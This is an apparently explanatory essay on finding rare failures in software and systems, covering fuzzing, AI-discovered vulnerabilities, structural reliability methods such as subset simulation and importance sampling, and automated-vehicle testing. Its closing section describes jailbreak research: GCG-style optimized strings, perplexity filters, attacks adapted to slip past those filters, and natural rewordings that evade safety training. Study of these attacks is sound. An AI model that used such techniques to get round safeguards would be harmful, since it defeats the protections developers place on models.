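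A generated file can follow the grammar of a format and still make no sense. A grammar can ensure that a program's brackets match, but usually not that the program defines a variable before using it. *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing* (2020) reports that most of the JavaScript AFL produced broke the grammar. It also reports that the grammar-based generator Grammarinator produced 100,000 inputs, of which only a few were semantically valid.

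*Bootstrapping Fuzzers for Compilers of Low-Resource Language Dialects Using Language Models* (2025) covers compilers, which translate source code into a form that a machine can run. Inputs drawn at random from a grammar all had correct syntax, but only 0.01% were strictly valid. Using them as seeds often made fuzzing worse, and in three projects it reduced the code reached by 1% to 27%. Seeds from a language model that had to follow the grammar worked much better. On the Triton compiler, they let the fuzzer Grammarinator reach 6,800 lines of code, compared with 3,300 with the random seeds. The random seeds probably failed a later check, much as random bytes fail the first one.

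### Extreme integers

Many fuzzers also insert numbers from a fixed list. AFL's list includes −1, 0, 127, 255, 32,767, 65,535 and 2,147,483,647, several of which are the largest values that fit in one, two or four bytes. If a program adds 1 to the largest number it can store, the result often wraps round to zero or to a large negative number, and the program may then set aside far too little memory. A fuzzer choosing four bytes at random would produce 2,147,483,647 about once in 4.3 billion tries, but one choosing from a list of a few dozen values would produce it quickly.

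The list works like boundary value analysis done without knowledge of the program. It covers limits that come from the way computers store numbers, but not limits specific to one program, such as the parcel company's 20 kg. Like the date 31 December, the values on the list needn't be rare in use. For example, 255 usually means white in a greyscale image. The list makes some faults much easier to find, but this doesn't show that most faults occur at extreme values.

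### Failures in code that fuzzers have already run

Coverage feedback rewards a fuzzer for reaching a line, but the line may fail only for particular values. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* illustrates this with a small web server. A fuzzer ran one of the server's functions 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by 4,312 minus a number in the user's request, so it fails only when that number is 4,312. That value isn't extreme or on AFL's list. If the fuzzer chose a two-byte number uniformly at random for each run, it would have about a 3% chance of choosing 4,312 at least once in 1,910 runs.

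A tester can reduce this problem by dividing the possible values of an important variable into ranges and counting each range as new coverage when an input first reaches it. The fuzzer then keeps the inputs that reach new ranges, and the tester can make the ranges narrower where failures seem more likely. Doing this for every variable would create too many cases, so the tester has to choose which variables to divide.

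Fuzzers also avoid some extremes because testing them is slow. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte, but a flaw in libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, required an input of more than two gigabytes. Fuzzers typically stop each run after a fraction of a second, but a flaw in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours to trigger. Both flaws are edge cases in the sense that they require an extreme input size or running time, and a fuzzer's results will understate how many such flaws exist.

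Other flaws survive because the fuzzer never runs the code that contains them. A GitHub researcher found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library, after seven years of continuous fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for open-source projects. The fuzzers had reached only about 19% of GStreamer's code.

### Old flaws that AI models found

In 2026, AI models found many flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported 22 more vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity (*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported tests of a stronger model (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*,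 2026). They ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points in software from the OSS-Fuzz collection, and it produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity grades and a smaller number of more severe ones.

The February and April accounts describe four flaws in enough detail to see what kind of input triggers them:

| Software | Input that triggers the flaw | Sense in which it is an edge case |
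|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, which plays video | A frame with 65,536 slices, when real frames have a handful | Extreme value |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | A network acknowledgement with a starting number far outside the range of a real connection | Extreme value, and outside the support of normal traffic |
| CGIF, which processes GIF images | Image data that becomes longer when compressed | Unusual, though the image need not be malformed |
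| OpenSC, which reads smart cards | Pieces of text that are too long when joined, after many other conditions have been met | Unusual combination |

The FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old and the OpenBSD flaw was 27. Extreme inputs trigger both, but a list of extreme integers would not have been enough to find the FFmpeg flaw, because the frame has to contain 65,536 slices. A fuzzer can write that number into a file in one step, but this does not create the slices. The CGIF flaw depends on a particular sequence of operations, so tests could have missed it even if they had run every line and branch of the library. In OpenSC, fuzzers had rarely reached the faulty line.

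These examples somewhat support searching extreme inputs, but they are a poor sample of software failures. The researchers picked them because they were interesting, and more than 99% of the vulnerabilities found by April were still unpatched and so mostly secret. The team also looked mainly for memory errors, which often occur when something is larger than the space reserved for it, so extreme quantities were likely to appear. Years of use and fuzzing had already removed many of the faults that more ordinary inputs would reveal.

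The models found these flaws by searching the code rather than sampling inputs. In the April work, a model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, giving high ratings to code that reads data from the internet. Separate copies of the model then read the most promising files, formed hypotheses about what might go wrong, and ran the program to check. For OpenSC, Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing without success, then searched for a type of operation that often causes errors. A tester who can read the code doesn't have to guess whether failing inputs will be ordinary or strange.

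### Why each further bug costs more

A fuzzer that has stopped finding bugs won't find many more just by running on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined fuzzing runs on almost 300 programs, totaling more than four years of processor time. Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of additional bugs found in a fixed time rose by roughly the same amount, so finding linearly more bugs required exponentially more machines.

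If a fuzzer's inputs trigger bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs after n tests is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose a program has five bugs, and the chance that a single test triggers them is 1 in 1,000 for the first, 1 in 10,000 for the second, and so on down to 1 in 10 million. A thousand tests will probably find the first bug, but finding each further bug takes about ten times as many tests as the one before. The results suggest that real bugs have a similarly wide range of probabilities.

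Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times. For example, they treated 512 machines as one machine running 512 times as fast. Real machines would be slower than this because they have to share their discoveries. The direct evidence about vulnerabilities comes from only 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw, but counts of crashes and newly reached code followed a similar pattern. In some programs, extra machines helped even less.

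How likely a fuzzer is to trigger a bug depends on how it chooses its inputs. In the picture example, random bytes would almost never trigger the fault, but slightly altered files triggered it within one or two tries. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, changing the seeds or how it alters them may therefore help more than adding machines.

### Estimating the remaining risk

A long run without a crash doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs, but it gives evidence about what the next test may find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate how many animals belong to species they have never seen. For a fuzzer, a species can be a path through the code combined with whether the program crashed.

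Suppose 1,000 tests of the picture program take 12 different paths, three of which occur only once. If we set aside one test, its path is new compared with the other 999 only if no other test took it. That is true of three tests in 1,000, so the next test has about a 0.3% chance of taking a new path. In general, the Good-Turing estimate of this chance is

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. A first crash would count as new behaviour, so its probability can't be higher than the true chance of seeing something new.

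Böhme applied this to AFL running on a library that reads JPEG photographs. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, giving an estimated risk of about 7 in a million per test. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate fell to about 8 in 10 million. AFL ran tests so quickly that, even at that rate, it would find a new path about every 15 minutes.

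The estimate applies only to the inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds, so it is not a failure rate in deployment. It also does not measure security, because an attacker who has found one failing file can send it every time.

Coverage feedback also makes risk harder to estimate, because the fuzzer changes its input distribution whenever it keeps a new file. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the risk in these runs.

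The estimate can also be too high if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, since one test may reach many new pieces at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth test enters a rarely visited part of a program. The number of pieces that have run only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that run at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's.

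### When cheap random tests are better

Like adaptive random testing, any careful method of choosing tests can be less efficient than random testing if each test takes too long. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated how much extra time is worth spending. They divided a program's inputs into k groups, so that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none does. Their ideal systematic method tests each group exactly once, in random order, and takes c units of time per test. Random testing takes one unit per test but may test the same group repeatedly.

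Suppose the tester wants to have tested groups that together contain a fraction x of all inputs. The systematic method needs ckx units of time on average. After n random tests, a group containing a fraction p of the inputs is still untested with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected untested fraction. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so all k groups together add at most k/(en). Random testing therefore reaches x within k/(e(1 − x)) units, and is faster than the systematic method whenever

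c > 1 / (e x (1 − x)).

For x = 90%, a systematic test must take less than about 4.1 times as long as a random test to have any chance of being more efficient. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is about 41 milliseconds, or about 26 milliseconds if all the groups are the same size. For x = 99%, the general limit rises to 37 times the duration of a random test.

Slower tests are easier to justify when the aim is to find errors in very small groups of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 groups and the only faulty one contains a billionth of the inputs. A million random tests have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. A systematic method has the same chance with a single test, so each of its tests could take a million times as long as a random test before random testing became more efficient.

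AI audits are expensive tests of this kind, although they don't follow the ideal method. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per run. A fuzzing test costs a tiny fraction of a cent, but AI audits have found some flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once those are expected to find more errors per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this combination did at least about as well as the better of the two methods. The ideal systematic method in their model never tests the same group of inputs twice. No real tool can guarantee that, so switching later may work better in practice.

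## How reliability engineers locate the likeliest failures

Fuzzers usually record only whether a program crashed and which code it ran. Structural engineers can measure how close a simulated bridge or building came to failing, so even trials without a failure help them search for the conditions that cause one. They need this information because each simulation is slow and the failures they study may occur less than once in a million trials.

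### Loads, strengths and margins

Suppose a cable has an average strength of 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 8, and carries an average load of 52.5 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 6. Strength and load are independent and follow normal distributions. The cable breaks when the load exceeds the strength, so engineers calculate a margin

g = strength − load,

which is negative when the cable fails. The average margin is 47.5 tonnes and its standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10 tonnes. Zero is therefore 4.75 standard deviations below the average, which gives a failure probability of about one in a million.

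Real structures are much more complicated. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes problems with about 1,000 inputs, which may include a building's dimensions, its materials and the load on it at each moment. Engineers have to run a simulation to find the margin for each combination of inputs, so they can't calculate the failure probability with a formula. They have studied failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a billion.

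The simplest approach is to draw N inputs at random from the engineers' best estimate of the deployment distribution, and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of the result, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when p is small.

To bring the relative standard error down to 10%, the engineer has to see about 100 failures. For a failure probability of one in a million, that takes 100 million trials. At one minute per simulation, one computer would need 190 years.

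The accuracy of plain simulation doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the shape of the failure set (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*), so it works equally well for failures in the tails and in interior pockets. Faster methods need fewer trials because they assume something about where the failures are, and they can go badly wrong if that assumption is false.

### The design point

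The first-order reliability method begins by converting every input to a scale on which it follows a standard normal distribution. On this scale, density depends only on distance from the centre, so the failing input with the highest density is the one nearest the centre. Engineers call it the design point, or the most probable failure point.

Let β be its distance from the centre. If the boundary between safe and failing inputs is flat, the failure probability is

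P(F) = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This works because the density looks the same in every direction. We can rotate the axes until one of them points at the design point, and the system then fails exactly when a single normal variable exceeds β.

At the cable's design point, the strength is 3.8 standard deviations below average and the load is 2.85 standard deviations above average, so both are 69.6 tonnes. The distance from the centre is √(3.8² + 2.85²) = 4.75, which gives the same failure probability as before, one in a million.

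This method formalises the assumption that failures lie at the edge of the distribution. It looks for the failure point closest to the centre and treats everything nearer as safe. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, notes that in most engineering problems the failure regions lie away from the centre. This is partly because engineers design structures to carry more than their ordinary loads, whereas spreadsheets and image classifiers are built without a comparable margin.

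Even a failure far from the centre needn't involve an extreme value of any single input. Suppose the margin depends equally on 1,000 independent inputs instead of two, and β is still 4.75. At the design point, each input is only 4.75/√1000, or 0.15, standard deviations from its average, so no single input looks unusual. The failure probability is still one in a million. In the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates, one extreme coordinate caused every failure. The first-order method treats the two cases alike because its formula uses only the distance.

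Which failure is most likely also depends on the choice of scale. Vořechovský warns that if the conversion to the standard scale is nonlinear, the design point may not be the most likely failing input in the original units. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density therefore also applies here, and engineers avoid it only by agreeing on a standard scale.

### Where the design point misleads

A curved boundary can make the first-order answer far too low. Suppose a system has two inputs and fails whenever they lie outside a circle of radius 5 around the centre. The first-order method replaces the circle with a straight line at distance 5 and gives a failure probability of 2.9 in 10 million. The true value is 3.7 in a million, 13 times as high. With ten inputs and a sphere of the same radius, the first-order answer stays the same, but the true failure probability rises to 0.5%, nearly 19,000 times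 the first-order answer. Few real boundaries surround the centre on every side, and a second-order method can correct for moderate curvature near the design point.

A system can also have several separate failure regions. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, study a system with two inputs that fails if their product is above 12 or below −12. The failures lie in four regions, one in each corner of the plane. In 100 million random trials, the failure probability was 1.33 in a million, but the first-order formula with one design point gives only 0.48 in a million. An engineer can search again from other starting points, but cannot know how many regions remain.

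In high dimensions, the neighbourhood of the "most probable" failure, the design point, contains practically none of the failure probability. With 1,000 coordinates, as in the earlier example, practically every input lies about 31.6 from the centre, far beyond a design point at a distance of 4.75. A typical failing input is also about 31.6 from the design point.

If the boundary is flat, this does no harm, because the other 999 directions have no effect on failure and the formula remains exact. If it is curved, its shape near the design point may be a poor guide to its shape where failures happen. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, therefore questioned how much the design point matters in strongly nonlinear problems. Beck and Zuev consider first- and second-order methods inapplicable to systems with long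 input histories, such as a building that shakes throughout an earthquake. More generally, Schueller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis (2004), in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions*, found that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical in high ones, although some kinds of simulation still work.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws trials from a distribution that is richer in failures, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the density of the input distribution and q(x) the density the engineer samples from. The failure probability is

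P(F) = ∫ p(x) dx = ∫ [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx,

with both integrals taken over the failure set F. The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q. The engineer therefore gives each failing trial the weight p(x)/q(x), gives each passing trial zero, and averages the results. A failure that is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in use counts for a thousandth. The method is correct on average as long as q can produce every failing input that p can.

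The ideal choice is the input distribution restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x)/P(F) inside F, and 0 outside it.

Every trial then fails and has the weight P(F), so one trial gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this distribution, because writing it down requires the failure probability that the engineer is trying to find. But it shows that the ideal sampler produces failures in the same proportions as they occur in use, so it doesn't favour extreme failures over ordinary ones.

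Even a rough approximation can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a system fails when one standard normal input exceeds 4, plain simulation needs about 3.2 million trials to estimate the failure probability to within 10%, while sampling from a normal distribution centred at 4 needs about 450.

A poor choice of sampling distribution can make the estimate worse. The lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) give the example of a software project with ten tasks whose durations vary at random. The project takes about 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Owen first made all ten tasks four times as long on average. Most of the 10,000 simulated projects then received almost no weight and one had 43% of the total, so the results were about as informative as five equally weighted trials. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the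 critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 trials, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain simulation.

Owen knew which tasks mattered. When an engineer doesn't know which inputs matter, the problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose we raise the standard deviation of each of 1,000 normal inputs by just 10%. The logarithm of a trial's weight then has a standard deviation of 4.7, so weights one standard deviation apart differ by a factor of about 110, and a few trials dominate the result. Katafygiotis and Zuev concluded that choosing a suitable sampling distribution in advance is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems in high dimensions.

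### Keeping a share of ordinary samples

An engineer who samples only near the expected failures may miss others. In the example with one normal input, suppose the system also fails in a small pocket around −2, where inputs are fairly common. A sampler centred at 4 almost never produces such a value, so it will usually miss the pocket. If it produces one, that trial receives a weight of about 9 million and far outweighs all the others.

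Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a simple safeguard. A defensive mixture draws a share λ of the trials from the original input distribution p and the rest from the failure-rich distribution q₀:

q(x) = λp(x) + (1 − λ)q₀(x).

Since q(x) is always at least λp(x), no weight p(x)/q(x) can exceed 1/λ. If a tenth of the trials are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 10. Hesterberg generally set the share of ordinary trials between 0.1 and 0.5, and used more of them when he was less sure of q₀.

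The protection sacrifices little accuracy if the engineer's guess was good. Hesterberg estimated the 1% upper tail of a normal distribution from 40 trials at a time, and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Compared with plain sampling, a sampler centred on the edge of the tail reduced the mean squared error about 36-fold. Replacing 10% of its trials with ordinary ones still gave a 33-fold reduction, and replacing half gave a 19-fold one.

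A defensive mixture is an inefficient way to find interior pockets of failure. If one ordinary input in 1,000 falls in a pocket, and 10% of 10,000 trials use ordinary inputs, those 1,000 trials have about a 63% chance of hitting it, the same as 1,000 trials of plain simulation. The mixture mainly keeps an unexpected failure from ruining the estimate and ensures that some trials still sample the centre.

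### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, avoids having to guess where the failures are. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, much as the chance of six heads in a row is the product of six chances of one half. With 1,000 samples per level, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the input distribution and calculate the margin g for each.
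2. Keep the 100 with the smallest margins. Set a threshold just above them, so that about a tenth of all inputs have a margin below it.
3. Start a random walk from each of these 100 inputs. At every step, change the input slightly in a way that preserves the original distribution, but reject any change that takes the margin above the threshold. Continue until there are again 1,000 inputs, all from the worst tenth.
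4. Keep the 100 worst of these, lower the threshold and repeat. The samples now represent the worst hundredth, then the worst thousandth, and so on.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the samples fail, and multiply the fractions together.

If F₁, F₂ and so on are the shrinking sets of inputs below each threshold, the result is an estimate of

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_last).

Subset simulation estimates a failure probability of one in a million as the product of about six conditional probabilities of a tenth each. Beck and Zuev calculate that it needs about 800 times fewer trials than plain simulation at this probability, so 10% accuracy takes about 125,000 trials instead of 100 million.

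The random walk also works with many inputs. A standard random walk changes every coordinate and then accepts or rejects the whole move, which works badly in high dimensions. Au and Beck's version accepts or rejects each coordinate's change separately, then checks the margin. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why this solves the problem.

### When worse-looking inputs lead the wrong way

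Subset simulation still assumes that inputs with smaller margins lead towards the main failure region. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed small examples where this assumption is false.

In one of them, a system has two normal inputs, u₁ and u₂, and fails if u₁ exceeds 4 or u₂ exceeds 5. Failures through u₁ are about 110 times as common. But the two margins shrink at different rates:

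| Value of the input | Margin for u₁ | Margin for u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | below 0 | 0 |

The system's margin is the smaller of the two. At a value of 2, u₂ looks much more dangerous than u₁, so the algorithm keeps inputs with a large u₂ and discards the others. The random walk can't get back to the common failures because it would have to cross inputs whose margins are above the threshold, which it rejects. A run that goes this way finds only the failures through u₂ and estimates the failure probability as about 3 in 10 million instead of 3.2 in 100,000.

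Kanjilal and Bect ran subset simulation on this example 10,000 times, with 500 samples per level. Most runs grossly underestimated the failure probability, and the typical error was a factor of about 78. An engineer who ran the method once here would therefore probably get an estimate that is far too low. The average of all 10,000 estimates was 3.23 in 100,000, which is almost exactly right, but only because a few estimates were much too high.

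Breitung also objects that the result can depend on how the engineer writes the margin. Take a system that fails if u₁ is above 5 or u₂ is below −4, with margins 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂. Subset simulation correctly estimates the failure probability at about 3.2 in 100,000. Suppose the engineer then records the second margin in centimetres instead of metres, which multiplies it by 100. The first margin is now the smaller one for almost every input, so the algorithm moves toward u₁ = 5 and will usually estimate about 3 in 10 million, even though the failure set and the input distribution haven't changed. Breitung reports the same drop after replacing the second margin with a curve that reaches zero at the same point, although the curve he prints would have to be scaled up to have this effect. The first-order method doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the distance to the boundary, which doesn't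 depend on how the margin is written.

In another of Breitung's examples, one input follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 but has a much heavier tail beyond that, as a load might if rare storms differed in kind from ordinary weather. Extreme values of that input cause most failures, but the algorithm's samples follow the pattern near the centre and move towards the wrong part of the boundary. A tester who looked for extremes of that one input would do better.

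Breitung designed these two-dimensional examples to be difficult for subset simulation, so they don't show how often it fails on real structures. They mainly show that the method can fail with no sign of failure in its output. An engineer can plot the margin in two dimensions and see what went wrong, but not with 1,000 inputs.

### Methods for several failure regions

Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a system with four equally likely failure regions. It found all four in nine runs, three in 29, two in 11 and only one in the remaining run. He expected such omissions to make the estimated failure probability too low. However, when Kanjilal and Bect repeated a very similar test 10,000 times, the average estimate was slightly too high. With 500 samples per level, it was 1.52 in a million, compared with a true value of 1.33 in a million. Because the regions are equally likely, when the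 random walk loses one of them, extra samples in the others make up for it. An engineer can therefore get roughly the right failure probability, which may be enough to certify a bridge, while missing a quarter or more of the failure set, which is a problem for anyone who wants to repair every weakness.

Kanjilal and Bect's method, directional subset simulation, divides the input space into wedges that spread out from the centre. Each wedge has its own threshold, so the algorithm doesn't stop sampling in one direction just because another seems closer to failure at first. On Breitung's example with mismatched margins, two well-chosen wedges cut the typical error from a factor of 78 to about 3, with only 6% more simulations. But when the dividing line put the main failure region and half of the smaller one in the same wedge, the method did no better than ordinary subset simulation. Choosing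 good wedges requires some idea of where the failures are. Without that, an engineer could divide the space by the sign of each input, but 20 inputs would give more than a million wedges.

Adaptive importance sampling has a similar weakness. It moves the sampling distribution towards the failures it finds, then samples again. Owen shows a case with two equally likely failure regions, in which the sampler settles on one and underestimates the failure probability by about half. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, instead adapt a set of sampling distributions at once, each with its own centre and spread. They lower the failure threshold in stages, as subset simulation does, reuse the trials from earlier stages, and weight every trial against the combined mixture. On benchmark problems, including some with many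 inputs, they report more accurate estimates from fewer samples than competing methods. Using several starting points makes the search less likely to miss a failure region, but it could still miss one.

Vořechovský's method needs only a pass or fail result from each trial, so it avoids Breitung's problem of following a misleading margin. It assumes that an untested input behaves like the nearest tested one, and chooses each new test to classify as much probability as possible as safe or failing. It works best when a failure region extends outwards without limit, as it does when a heavier load is always worse. However, Vořechovský warns that it may miss small, closed failure regions scattered among safe inputs, because safe tests can surround such a region without landing in it. Such interior regions are therefore hard to find even for a method that doesn't follow a margin.

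### Testing automated vehicles

Automated driving is a much less orderly system for these methods to search. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how the industry tests driving systems, describes one approach based on subset simulation. It learns a distribution of traffic scenarios from real-world data, simulates scenarios drawn from it and gives each one a risk score. The score replaces the structural engineer's margin, and the algorithm uses it to generate rarer and more dangerous scenarios. Practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but the large number of variables in a traffic scenario is a key limitation.

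The risk score also brings back Breitung's problem. If the score depends on the gap to the vehicle in front, for example, the search will move towards tailgating. It might never find a crash in which the software misclassifies a distant stationary lorry as a bridge, because the score would indicate little risk until the last few seconds.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes such methods from simplified academic driving models to a commercial self-driving truck system. It uses two learned forms of importance sampling, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. In simulation, both found rare failures, while plain random testing found none. That comparison alone doesn't show how rare the failures were. If 1,000 random trials all pass, for instance, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 (at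 95% confidence).

One scenario in the truck study is a cut-in, where another vehicle moves into the lane ahead. Truck drivers meet this every day, so the traffic situation is not an edge case. The study also examines the pattern of sensor noise behind the failures, using principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by the few directions in which they vary most. Sensors make many separate errors over several seconds, and a crash could come from one very large error or from a long run of small ones that all make the other vehicle seem farther away than it is. In the second case, every reading would be ordinary and only the combination rare, as in the example where 1,000 inputs each moved by 0.15 standard deviations. Random testing missed the failures, which is consistent with either explanation.

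A tester who finds a few crashes also learns little about the rest of the failure set. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common methods of searching for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of that set. The paper proposes an importance sampling estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples, so a tester can state how far the estimated failure probability may be from the true one.

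Such guarantees apply to the distribution of simulated scenarios, which may differ from the deployment distribution. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises some studies for reporting failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. Tests on public roads raise the same concern, because developers may choose routes with many hazards to save time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) suggests that importance sampling could make the results of such tests measurable. If a test route has ten times as many difficult junctions per kilometre as ordinary driving, developers should give each failure at those junctions a tenth of the weight when calculating the failure rate per kilometre.

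## Whether successful jailbreaks use strange or ordinary text

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it not to give. Some jailbreaks contain strings of characters that no person would type, while others read like a student's homework question. To compare them, researchers usually measure how unusual the text is by its perplexity.

### Perplexity

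A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is low when the model predicts a text well. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

This amounts to multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens, taking the nth root, and dividing 1 by the result.

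Suppose a message has four tokens, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, so the perplexity is (1/0.004)^(1/4), or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If we replace the last token with one whose probability is one in a million, the perplexity rises to 100. In a message of 100 tokens, the same replacement would raise it only from 4 to about 4.5, because perplexity averages over the whole text.

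A message that nobody has ever sent can still have low perplexity if each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so perplexity is more useful than counting exact strings. But it doesn't account for who is asking, why, or how often people send such a message. The plain request for poison instructions, for example, is fluent but rare. An error log full of serial numbers has high perplexity, although programmers paste such logs into chatbots every day. A page that repeats one word has very low perplexity, though hardly anyone would send it.

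### Optimized strings and perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers adapted the gradient attack from images to text. Their method, GCG, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens in that string to make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string is usually gibberish, so a developer can try to block it by rejecting prompts with high perplexity.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured how much such a filter helps. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens, and used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before it. Their filter rejects a prompt if any stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped the original GCG attack and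 another attack called PRS. The researchers then changed the attacks to use only tokens that would pass the filter. These are the average success rates on ten open models:

| Attack | What the attack searches for | Success without the filter | Success of the adapted attack with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | A string of tokens inside a fixed, fluent text | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | A string of tokens after the request | 28% | 24% |
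| AutoDan | A variation on a handwritten jailbreak | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A new wording of the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A string of fairly likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

The filter is lenient enough that a very strange prompt can pass. Boreiko and colleagues used a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a perplexity of 32,000, which is below the filter's limit.

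PRS surrounds its optimized string with fluent text. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) describes the attack as a mixture of a hypothetical scenario, instructions not to refuse and an optimized string. The overall success rate doesn't measure how much each part contributed, so it isn't enough to conclude that jailbreaks work best with strange text. The need for strange tokens also varied between models. The original PRS attack relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in the trillion-token collection when it targeted Llama 2 7B, but it used more natural pairs against the later Llama 3.1 8B, even without a filter.

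Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. GCG succeeded 36% of the time on Llama 2 7B in Boreiko's tests, but only 4.2% of the time in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), where a person labelled the answers. Wan and colleagues also had eight automated evaluators judge the same answers from two models, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The choice of judge therefore affects the success rate, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 4.2% and 36%. The two teams also used different requests and ran the attack differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates can be meaningfully compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each study measures its own accurately.

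### Fluent rewordings and random variations

Fluent jailbreaks easily pass perplexity filters. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, 2024) tested natural questions related to harmful requests that models normally refuse. They had a model write the questions without telling it to attempt a jailbreak, and they did not optimize the results. They tried many questions per request and succeeded for 82% of the requests on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. A single question would have succeeded less often.

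Addepalli and colleagues divide text into nested regions. The outermost region contains every possible string, including gibberish. The next contains only meaningful text, and the third contains only natural text like the model's original training data. Safety training examples cover only a small part of this natural text. The researchers place optimized strings in the outermost region, handwritten jailbreaks in the region of meaningful but unnatural text, and their own questions in the natural region.

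The natural questions also withstood defences that randomly alter a prompt or replace words with synonyms, though these defences stopped many other attacks. This suggests that the natural questions lay in wider failure regions than optimized strings, which can stop working after a few small changes. However, a naturally worded question may still be rare among the messages users send.

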